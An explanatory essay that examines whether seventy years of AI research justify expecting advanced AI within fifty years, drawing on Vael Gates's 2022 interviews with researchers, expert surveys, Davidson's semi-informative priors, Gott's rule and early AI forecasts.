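# Does the history of AI research justify expecting advanced AI within fifty years?

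## The argument, where it was put to researchers, and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking. It took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and some of its founders already had in mind a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. People have long asked when such a machine will arrive, and one popular argument relies more on history than on the machines themselves. AI research is young, its leading method is much younger, and human life has changed beyond recognition since people took up farming. From this, people conclude that it is reasonable to expect machines that can do people's jobs within about fifty years.

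In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers and put this reasoning to most of them in some version of the same short speech. *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), the transcript of a conversation with a computational neuroscientist whose name Gates replaced with a code, contains one version. The speech starts in 2012, when AlexNet, a program for recognising objects in photographs, set off what Gates calls the deep learning revolution. Ten years later there was GPT-3, a text-writing program from the company OpenAI that could also translate, write some computer code and do some mathematics. Gates said that if the money keeps coming, young people keep entering the field, companies and countries keep competing, and algorithms and hardware keep improving as they have, "we might very well scale to very general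 systems, or we may not". Researchers might hit a ceiling and need a new paradigm. Gates then asked whether, by any route, there would ever be a CEO AI or a scientist AI, and if so when.

Later in the same conversation, the neuroscientist suggested that deep learning could get stuck, so that in ten years general AI would look further away than it did in 2022. Gates took a longer view, answering that 10,000 years ago things did not change from one lifetime to the next, whereas people had worked on AI for only about seventy years and had come remarkably far. The remark is a little muddled, because the progress Gates credits to those seventy years is in "the scope of human power over their environment", which is much broader than AI. Gates also allowed that AI has had several booms and busts and that a bust in deep learning would be no surprise, but expected the work to continue because it is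 so valuable economically.

In a Stanford talk that June, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", Gates (2022) again pointed out the field's youth, and added that some people think AI should have got much further by now. Others have made the argument too. Around the tenth anniversary of the 2012 breakthrough, VentureBeat interviewed Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers of deep learning, who expected rapid progress to continue and rejected the charge that the method had "hit a wall". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also compared AI with an earlier upheaval. In a conversation that Stanford GSB (2026) published in June, he said that artificial general intelligence could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

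### The argument as premises

Gates was starting conversations, not writing a proof, and the version below is tidier than anything in the transcripts:

1. People have worked on AI for only about seventy years.
2. Deep learning has led the field only since 2012, and in that time it has produced systems with wider and wider abilities.
3. The things that drove this progress (money, talent, algorithms, hardware) will keep growing.
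4. If they keep growing, a fully general system will follow, either from scaling up present methods or by way of a new paradigm.
5. Human life has changed so much since the start of farming that the sheer size of the change is no reason to rule out advanced AI.

Therefore it is reasonable to expect advanced AI within fifty years.

Gates never named fifty years as a deadline in the conversation with the neuroscientist. The figure comes from elsewhere in the project. Gates usually asked people to picture the world at least fifty years ahead, and when the team later sorted the answers about timing, the nearest category was "0-50 years". Fifty years from the interviews is 2072, and fifty years from December 2026 is 2076. The difference hardly affects the logic, but anyone who makes the argument today also has to account for four more years of evidence.

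Few people would dispute the field's age, but what follows from it is much less clear. Seventy years without a general system might count as a short trial or as seventy failures, and deciding which takes some probability theory and a look at what earlier researchers expected. Testing the claim about progress since 2012 means comparing what systems could do in one year with what they could do a few years later. Whether the inputs can keep growing depends mostly on the supply of money, chips, electricity and data. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that every input had mattered substantially, the falling cost of computation most of all, so a shortage of any one of them would probably slow progress.

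The step from more inputs to a general system is the hardest to test, because it is a claim about what causes general ability and nobody has yet seen the end result. The neuroscientist disputed both this step and the one before it, accepting that AI's abilities were growing exponentially but objecting that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", so a curve that is about to flatten can look just like one that is not. The neuroscientist also argued that every advance takes many separate steps, any of which could fail and leave current technology under a ceiling. Gates's wording already allows for a ceiling, since either more scaling or a new paradigm would satisfy it. That makes the argument harder to refute but also harder to support, because progress since 2012 is some evidence of how fast deep learning improves but very little evidence of how long people would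 need to find whatever replaces it.

Gates's reason for expecting work to survive a bust also has a gap. The neuroscientist agreed that AI was too profitable for people to abandon, but pointed out that nobody has to build general AI to make money. Companies could profit from narrower products for decades. Strong commercial demand is therefore good evidence that AI research will continue, but weaker evidence that it will continue towards general AI.

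The premise about farming comes from economic history. Unlike the others, it can at best remove the objection that the world does not change that much. It is not evidence of which change is coming or when.

The phrase "reasonable to expect" covers different levels of confidence. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a four-in-five chance of arriving by 2076 can accept the conclusion, and so can someone who puts the chance at one in five and thinks that is high enough to plan for. The history might well support the weaker claim without supporting the stronger one.

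### Neural networks, training and compute

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Given a photograph as a list of numbers, the network processes it layer by layer to produce an answer such as "cat". Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

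The network's weights are set by training, not by hand. They start more or less random, so the network gives bad answers at first. Training compares its answers with the right ones, nudges each weight in the direction that would have shrunk the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. GPT-3 was trained this way on text to predict the next word. The neuroscientist in Gates's interview named two things that limit such training: the size and quality of the data, and how long the process runs. Many processors working in parallel can do more training in the same time, which explains the interest in compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines compute as the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. Training compute is a narrower quantity,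 the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model.

After the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers mostly wrote programs that followed hand-made rules, and the field went through two long slumps. (Counted from Dartmouth, AI turned seventy in 2026. Gates's talk dates its birth to 1952, which makes it seventy in 2022.) In the mid-1980s Hinton and others popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to work out how to adjust every weight in a network. Neural networks were still out of favour through the 1990s and early 2000s, as Mitchell recalls in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, but Hinton persisted with them. In 2012 AlexNet, running on graphics chips designed for video games, beat the best rival methods at recognising images, and deep learning took over. The language model GPT-3 followed in 2020, and ChatGPT brought such models to the general public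 in November 2022. By 2025 researchers were measuring how well AI did ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

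### What would count as success

In this argument, advanced AI means a general system able to do the cognitive work of essentially all present human jobs. The definition follows Gates, who described in his speech a system whose cognitive capacities could replace all current jobs "whether or not we choose to" replace them. Such a system would count as advanced AI even if every firm kept its accountants because of law, habit or affection. Because the definition covers only present jobs, new occupations invented in 2050 would not make the goal harder to reach.

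A high score on separate tasks is far from the ability to do a whole job. For their catalogue, Mertens and colleagues chose text tasks that a language model could in principle address and asked whether the output was good enough to use. A job also involves deciding which task comes next, noticing mistakes in last month's work, and taking responsibility for all of it. A system might complete 95% of a lawyer's separate tasks and still be unable to replace the lawyer.

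Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the more familiar term, but it has no agreed meaning, so a prediction of "AGI by 2030" could use any of the following definitions. Gates used the term as a loose label for advanced AI, and in the June talk borrowed Wikipedia's definition, roughly the ability to learn any intellectual task that a person can. Sarma and colleagues discuss a family of definitions. The definition in OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying what "most" covers. Another requires performance at the level of the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. A third compares machines with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%. Some forecasters have used much easier tests. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a system would count as "weakly general" if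 it could pass a certain kind of conversation test and a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, do reasonably well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and learn one old Atari game.

Surveys of researchers also use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, count HLMI as achieved once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. That standard is stricter than advanced AI in two ways. It includes physical work, such as wiring a new house, and it includes cost, so a machine that matched a surgeon's judgement at ten times the surgeon's salary would fail. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), set a lower standard, a machine that could "carry out most human professions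 at least as well as a typical human". The dates the two surveys report for HLMI are therefore not directly comparable.

The other term, full automation of labour, means that for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, within the fifty-year window, but even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116, forty years outside it. The forecasts differ this much even though the two targets are almost the same as defined, since an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one big task.

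Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation came after several others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through real jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have read it as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. This is easy to believe because Sarma and colleagues misread it the same way. Their summary says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording.

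Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is part of widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity or employment. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no great effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Gates's question was about capability, so a slow effect on employment would not by itself count against the argument.

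### What the researchers answered

Of the 97 interviewees, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and five were chosen through outside recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's page. The invitation offered payment and asked in general terms about the benefits and risks of AI, but did not mention AI safety or the risks from advanced AI, which were Gates's main interest. The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Nine in ten interviewees were men, about half were thirty or younger, and doctoral students were the largest group.

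Gates recalled that the response rate to the email was usually below 5%, and thought this had skewed the sample towards "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work", or who wanted the money. It is unclear how this affected the answers on timing. People willing to spend an hour discussing the future of AI may take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. But Gates noted in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the first batch to appear, that most interviewees had not thought much about the world fifty or more years ahead, so many of their answers were probably first thoughts.

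At some point in the conversation 75% of the interviewees said that advanced AI would happen, and the team counted 22% as saying that it never would. Within the 75%, the answers about timing were as follows:

| When advanced AI would arrive | Share of those who said it would |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| In more than 200 years | 18% |
| Very uncertain, with a wide range | 28% |

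The shares add up to 118% because some people gave more than one answer during an hour-long conversation. The same thing happened with the yes-or-no question. Thirty people said at some point that advanced AI would not happen, and nine of them also gave a date for it. In the four cases the team checked, the date came later in the conversation, so these people may have changed their minds while talking.

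The 32% is a share of the 75%, so it amounts to roughly a quarter of everyone Gates interviewed. These researchers named a date within fifty years just after hearing the case for continued progress. Those who gave a wide range presumably thought fifty years possible too, so a quarter understates how many did. But it is far from a consensus that advanced AI should be expected within fifty years, and the most common answer was 50 to 200 years.

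These percentages are also rough because one person, who had not conducted the interviews and could see who had said what, assigned most of the answers to categories. Gates corrected some of the labels but did not check them all. Differences of a few points between categories are not meaningful. But even if many answers were mislabelled, there would still be a majority for "eventually" and a minority for "within fifty years".

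A bigger worry is that the researchers heard about AlexNet, GPT-3 and the growing investment before Gates asked them when advanced AI would come. Gates also argued back. When the team followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The answers are therefore a poor guide to what researchers thought before the interview, though a better one to how they reacted to the argument.

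The researchers were interviewed just before a run of striking results. Gates finished the main set of 86 interviews on 4 March 2022, and noted in June that several powerful new models had appeared in April and May. ChatGPT followed in November. In the team's breakdown by field, nobody who worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, gave a date within fifty years. The numbers in each field are small, so this may be partly chance, but these specialists showed no sign of expecting general AI sooner than other researchers did, even though their own field was about to advance sharply.

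Some of those who said "never" held that human biology or creativity is special, or that a machine would need a body and something like a childhood. Gates usually replied that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. This is a fair answer to the claim that general AI is impossible, but it doesn't help predict when it will arrive, since evolution took billions of years. The most common reason for "never" was that people could not see advanced AI coming out of the progress they had watched so far. They were looking at the same history as Gates, but took it as evidence against advanced AI.

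## What seventy years of research without success implies by itself

Suppose someone knew only that people began trying to build a general AI system in 1956 and had not succeeded by December 2026. That person could calculate a chance of success in the next fifty years, but the answer would depend mostly on what they believed before the attempts began and what they count as an attempt. Assumptions that seem reasonable at first give answers from about 2% to 87%.

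### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. We can apply his method to AI by treating each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance, p, of producing advanced AI. Laplace represented complete ignorance about p by assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

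If the chance of success each year is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(n + 1). So before research began, the chance of seventy straight failures was 1/71, and the chance of 120 was 1/121. Given the seventy failures so far, the chance of fifty more is 1/121 divided by 1/71, which is 71/121. The chance of success by 2076 is therefore 50/121, or 41%. By the same method, the chance of success in the year after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 72 for 2027.

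The 41% chance rests on an absurd assumption, though the figure itself doesn't sound absurd. With no failures yet on record in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out that anyone with common sense knows that very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, which ought not to matter. Using two-year trials lowers the chance of success in the first decade to 83%, and using one-month trials raises it to 99%.

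After seventy years, the length chosen for a trial makes almost no difference to the result of Laplace's rule, but the rule's excessive initial optimism still does. Davidson used the rule to get a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, then rejected the figure because of that optimism. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is close to the definition of advanced AI, but adds the condition about cost.

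### Gott's random moment

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same number by a different method. His 1993 *Nature* paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumes only that the reader is a random observer, with no special place in the history of whatever they observe. From this assumption and the age of the human species, Gott calculated with 95% confidence that the species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

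For AI, we are observing the wait for a general system, which has lasted seventy years so far. If it ends within the next fifty years, it will have lasted at most 120 years, which puts the present in the last 42% (50/120) of the wait. A random moment has a 42% chance of falling there, so the wait has a 42% chance of ending by 2076. In general, something n years old has an m/(n + m) chance of ending within m more years.

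Gott's answer is close to Laplace's 41% because both methods make the same assumption about how long such waits tend to be, although Gott's appears to assume nothing. Dividing each year into more and more trials moves Laplace's answer towards 50/120, which is exactly Gott's answer.

Gott first tried the idea on the Berlin Wall, as Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. In 1969, when the Wall was eight years old, Gott told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Larger tests also went well. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott followed the 313 world leaders in power on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. The formula gave a 95% range for each leader's remaining time in office, from 1/39 to 39 times the time already served. It was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one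 case still open. But for AI research the range runs from less than two years to 2,730 years, which is too wide to help anyone plan.

The tests also check the formula against many cases at once, whereas AI research is a single case of known age. The physicist Carlton Caves thinks this defeats the argument. His follow-up to the earlier critique, also titled *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), shows that the rule holds for something whose age nobody has looked up. Once the age is known, a forecast has to start from prior beliefs about how long such things last and rule out only the durations that are already too short. Gott's rule gives a fourteen-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28, just short of the world record. Gott answers that the formula works for a random dog and not for one chosen because it is old, but anyone who knows their dog's age also knows whether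 it is old.

Caves concludes that people should use Gott's rule only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale. The invention of a general machine fits this condition better than a dog's lifespan does, because nobody knows how long a species normally takes to invent one. But research projects in general have some track record, which the rule does not use.

Another limitation is that the rule gives the chance that the wait will end for any reason, including people giving up. Gott allowed for this in his forecast of the Chicago White Sox's next World Series title by adding "if the team still existed then". So 42% is the combined chance that researchers build a general system or stop trying, though stopping seems unlikely for now with so much money in the field.

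### Starting from a lower chance

Laplace's rule works as if researchers had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. To repair the rule, Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures, so that the chance of success in the first year, called the first-trial probability, is 1/N, where N can be as large as seems sensible. After n real failures, the chance for the next year has fallen to 1/(N + n).

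The chance that the next year fails is therefore (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance that the year after that also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule, which again gives 41% for the next fifty years after seventy years of failure. With N = 100 the probability is 50/219, or 23%. With N = 300, which Davidson prefers, it is 50/419, or 12%.

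Choosing a value for N means assigning an even chance to success within the first N − 1 years. For example, someone who picks N = 300 would have given even odds in 1956 that AGI would arrive by about 2255. That choice still implies a 25% chance of success in the first century.

If each trial is a calendar year and the count starts in 1956, the formula also gives at most about a 42% chance of advanced AI by 2076 after seventy years without success, however optimistic the starting assumption. Elapsed time alone therefore can't justify the view that advanced AI is more likely than not by then.

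Davidson's model has one more setting, the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. After a century of failure, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 a year with one imaginary success, to 1 in 300 with half a success, and only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson thought values between one half and one gave the most sensible results. Within that range, the choice matters much less than the first-year chance does.

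### Where the starting chance comes from

To choose N, Davidson looked at how long other difficult things have taken. This requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the new one. AI fits many such classes, since it is an ambitious technology that a scientific field wants to build, a possible upheaval in how people work, and a very hard intellectual problem. The table gives the starting chances that Davidson drew from four reference classes and what each implies for the next fifty years by the formula above.

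| Past or present cases | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next 50 years, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field set out to build: optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 30% |
| The same: cautious reading | 1 in 300 | 12% |
| The same: lower limit | 1 in 3,000 | 2% |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1 in 100 | at most 23% |
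| Developments that transformed work and society | at most 1 in 130 | at most 20% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 17% |

Davidson trusted the comparison with ambitious technologies most. The report lists eleven of them, with a median completion time of 75 years. For the limit from technologies under way in 2020, Davidson counted ten fields pursuing something transformative and expected less than half a success per decade among them. None of the ten can therefore have a very high chance of succeeding within a decade. The limit from transformative developments assumes that history contains two of them and that AGI must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AI the least.

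Davidson called all four arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Other people could choose different cases. The report's reviewers, for example, suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheap gold from lead, which would presumably lower the chance a lot. No formula can decide how closely AI resembles teleportation or the aeroplane.

The list of eleven is also obviously biased, as Davidson admits, because it contains only successes. Suppose that for every search on the list, another equally serious one is still going or was abandoned. Then a quarter of the searches, rather than half, would have succeeded within 75 years. That gives an N of about 226 and a 14% chance of AI in the next fifty years. The true number of forgotten searches is unknown, and projects that left no product are hard to count.

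### Four long searches

A few well-known cases show how much the answer depends on the start date. The later date in each row is when work began on the approach that succeeded, or that looked most likely to succeed.

| Goal | Early start | Later start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799, George Cayley sketches a fixed-wing aircraft | 1899, the Wright brothers begin | 1903, after 104 or 4 years |
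| Controlled energy from fission | 1903, physicists realise how much energy atoms hold | 1938, chemists split uranium | 1942, after 39 or 4 years |
| Turning one element into another | about AD 300, early alchemy | 1896, the discovery of radioactivity | 1919, after some 1,600 or 23 years |
| Electricity from fusion | 1946, first reactor patent | 1968, success of the Soviet tokamak design | no power station after 80 or 58 years |

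Gott's rule does well on flight. In 1869, seventy years after Cayley's sketch, it would have given a 42% chance of success within fifty years, and the Wrights flew 34 years later. It does badly on the alchemists' problem of turning one element into another. In 1869, after nearly sixteen centuries of failure, it would have given about a 3% chance of success within fifty years, but Ernest Rutherford reported turning nitrogen into oxygen in 1919. For fusion, its estimate was too high. In 1976, thirty years after the patent, it would have given a 63% chance of a working power station by 2026, but none has been built.

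A 3% event can happen without proving the forecast wrong. But the alchemists' failures were no evidence about what physicists could do, because alchemists worked with furnaces and acids, which cannot change an atom's nucleus. A forecaster in 1869 had no way of knowing this. The fission case is also a warning against counting every year without success as a year of searching. For most of the 39 years after 1903, very few people were trying to get energy out of atoms, and when a large, well-funded effort began, it needed only a few years.

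All four goals also look more clear-cut in hindsight than they did at the time. Physicists can now make gold from other elements, but only in tiny amounts and at vast expense, which would not have satisfied the alchemists.

### Restarting the clock in 2012

If the count of failures begins in 2012, as Gates's speech does, only fourteen years have failed, and some of the forecasts change dramatically:

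| Chance in the first year | Next 50 years, counting from 1956 | Next 50 years, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 41% | 77% |
| 1 in 50 | 30% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 31% |
| 1 in 300 | 12% | 14% |
| Gott's rule | 42% | 78% |

The reason is that N and n appear in the denominator only as a sum. Under Laplace's rule N is only 2, so nearly all the pessimism comes from the record of failure, and removing 56 of the seventy failures cuts the denominator from 121 to 65. With N = 300, the pessimism was there before any failures, so removing the same 56 cuts the denominator only from 419 to 363.

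Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If they initially put the chance of rain on any day at 1 in 2, they should now put it at 1 in 12. If they initially put it at 1 in 50, ten dry days are what they expected, and their estimate should drop only to 1 in 60. Ignoring the ten days would therefore change the first estimate a lot but the second very little.

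Because only the sum matters, ignoring 56 failures has the same effect as lowering N by 56. The 77% figure therefore relies on the very strong assumption that deep learning in 2012 had an even chance of producing advanced AI within a year. Anyone who believed that in 2012 should have been 93% sure that advanced AI would exist by now. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 had given equal weight to N = 2 and N = 300. The fourteen years since then would favour N = 300 by about 14 to 1, and their combined chance for the next fifty years would be 18%, much closer to the low figure than to the high one.

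Davidson's test for restarting the clock at a later date is whether failure before that date is strong evidence about the chance of success after it. There is a decent case for discounting the early decades, because computers were so slow that perhaps no program could have worked. Davidson considered starting the clock in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer that matched one estimate of the human brain's computing power. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the later start raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%.

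The year 2012 is harder to defend as a starting point. The goal was the same before and after, and neural networks were not new. More importantly, people chose 2012 because of a success that year. Gott refused to use the formula at weddings because guests are there to see a beginning, so they are not watching at a random moment. People who ask about the future of AI because deep learning has recently succeeded are in much the same position.

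Fusion research shows the risk of restarting the clock when a promising method appears. The Soviet results of 1968 were a real breakthrough, and most of the field switched to the new design. A forecaster who restarted the clock then and applied Gott's rule in 1982 would have put the chance of fusion power by 2032 at 78%. Anyone who restarts the clock for each promising method also has to count the promising methods that failed.

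It is probably sensible to count the early years at a discount. With any N of 100 or more, counting them in full and ignoring them give results that differ by at most eight percentage points, so the choice matters a lot only to people who started out very optimistic.

### Counting research instead of years

Counting each year of AI research as one trial seems odd, because only a handful of people worked on AI in 1960 and a vast number do now. If the amount of research has grown by 4% a year for seventy years and continues to, the next fifty years will contain about six and a half times as much research as all the years so far. Applying Gott's rule to years of work by individual researchers instead of calendar years then gives a 6.5/7.5, or 87%, chance of success by 2076.

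This argument has some merit. A person picked at random from everyone who will ever work on the problem is likely to live late in the search, when most of the researchers are working, so the end may be closer than a count of years suggests. The argument also gives by far the highest estimate anyone can get here without looking at what AI systems can do.

Davidson considered this way of counting and rejected it. It treats every year of a researcher's work as equally useful, however much research came before, but in most fields discoveries get harder to make. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. Technology would have improved faster and faster if later researchers had each contributed as much as the early ones. When research grows exponentially, this way of counting also puts most of the probability in a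 window of about twenty years, which is strangely precise for an estimate based on so little knowledge.

Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial, so going from 100 to 101 researcher-years counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000. If research grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and counting trials works just like counting calendar years. Davidson took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, so AI research growing at 4% would be slightly below normal. With N = 300, the chance for the next fifty years is then about 11%. The same growth in research gives either 87% or 11%, depending on whether a trial is a fixed amount of work or a fixed percentage increase.

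AI research has grown faster than 4% a year. Davidson used 11%, based on the number of published papers, and if that pace somehow lasted for fifty years, the chance would be about 21%. Davidson also tried counting 1% increases in the most compute used to train any one system, a figure that had been rising very fast.

### Davidson's results

Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when AI development was measured in calendar years, 8% when it was measured in research effort, and 15% when it was measured in training compute. After combining these estimates and assigning an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible to build, Davidson arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

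The low and high ends come from different choices of input, not from a statistical margin of error. To get 1%, Davidson used a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, ignored compute and gave a 20% weight to AGI being impossible. To get 18%, he used a starting chance of 1 in 100, gave most of the weight to start dates around 2000 or later, and counted research and compute far more heavily than calendar years.

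Epoch AI's plain-language guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives Davidson's central forecast as about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050, reaching 50% only some time after 2100. (The guide mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%. Davidson's figure is 1 in 300, and 4% is the resulting chance by 2036.) For a deadline in the 2070s, the forecast falls between the 11% for 2050 and the 20% for 2100, well below even the one-in-five chance that might justify a weak reading of "reasonable to expect".

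These forecasts date from 2021 and are already out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop occurs because five of the sixteen years have passed, and the method had given those years a substantial chance of success.

If two people both allow that AGI may be impossible, the one who was far more optimistic in 1956 can be far more pessimistic in 2026. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible in 1956 and otherwise followed Laplace would have considered seventy years of failure very unlikely if AGI was possible. After those seventy years, this person should be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible and give it only a 2% chance in the next fifty years. Someone with the same 20% doubt and N = 300 should be about 24% sure that it is impossible and give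 it a 9% chance in the next fifty years.

Davidson concluded that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. If someone starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 1,070. People who argue that AI will keep failing because it has failed for seventy years are relying mostly on their initial view of how hard the problem is. The record does count against extreme confidence that success is close, because such confidence would usually have been just as high decades ago.

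### Is a first-trial probability meaningful?

Many people object to the whole approach. They say there was no real chance of building AGI in 1957, so it makes no sense to ask how large the chance was. They argue that the chance changes over time, because an invention is impossible until the necessary parts exist and then quickly becomes almost inevitable. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, but by the 1870s several people were close to a practical one.

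One reply is that some inventing does look like repeated draws from a hat. Thomas Edison's laboratory tried thousands of materials for the filament of a light bulb, each with a small chance of working. But that search came at the end of a much longer history, after other people had worked out how to generate electricity and pump the air out of glass. The example therefore supports a constant chance of success over a few years, not over the centuries that Davidson needs.

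Davidson's better reply is that the formula doesn't require anyone to believe in the trials. It is a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and N sets its median. A person can choose N by asking how likely success seemed within the first hundred years, without thinking about 1957. To test whether the distribution's shape mattered, Davidson also built versions in which researchers must complete several independent parts of AGI. These gave almost no chance of success in the early years, as the critics want. With the chance over the first century held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Versions in which the steps had to come one after another were also within a factor of two of the original after about fifty years.

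This answers the complaint about 1957 but not the one about thresholds. The results stay close together only because Davidson's versions assume nothing about how many parts are still missing. Suppose we knew that three independent parts were missing and that researchers had been working on each since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous starting odds for each part, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 20% to 0.8%, although the chance by 2120 would still be 22%. Good evidence that only one part was missing, and that it was nearly finished, would raise the forecast just as sharply. So the critics are right that knowing what is missing would be far more useful than knowing how many years have passed. Davidson doesn't dispute this, and left such evidence out on purpose.

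### What the count leaves out

Davidson describes the exercise as a forecast by someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much research was going on and whether AGI had arrived. This person would not know about GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Each year they would hear the same "not yet", whether that year's best program could barely play draughts or could do a good part of an office worker's tasks.

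In 2021 Davidson thought that ignoring the capabilities of existing systems made the near-term forecasts too high, because those systems were clearly a long way from running a company or doing scientific research. Ignoring current capabilities now also pushes the forecasts down, because a forecaster who knows only that the research has not yet succeeded would have to count the year in which Mertens and colleagues saw AI improve at office tasks as one more failure.

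The method is also insensitive to the goal. Small changes in the definition of AGI could easily move the date of success by decades, but they would hardly affect a choice of N based on phrases like "ambitious technology". In 1956, a forecaster might have given rather similar odds to a general system and to a champion chess program, which took until 1997.

Davidson recommends a different approach whenever we can measure how far a field has come and how fast it is moving, as we can with the number of transistors on a chip. General intelligence has no agreed scale of that kind. But people have been estimating the remaining distance since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed.

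## What earlier predictions and setbacks show

People were forecasting thinking machines before AI had a name, and many of the dates they gave have long since passed. Probably the most common objection to the argument is that if the founders of the field were wrong to expect general AI by the 1980s, we shouldn't trust people who expect it by the 2070s.

The British mathematician Turing made one of the first dated forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) set out the plan for the workshop that named the field. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made four ten-year forecasts in a 1957 speech, published in 1958 and reproduced in full in Sullivan's *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997). Muehlhauser's *What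 Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a study for Open Philanthropy, is the best guide to later forecasts and traces many famous ones to their original sources.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, a questioner has at most a "70 percent chance of making the right identification" of the computer | About 2000 | Came true over twenty years late |
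| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | "A significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as using language | End of summer 1956 | Fell short of the organisers' hopes |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be "the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Came true in 1997, in effect |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Came true in 1996 at the earliest |
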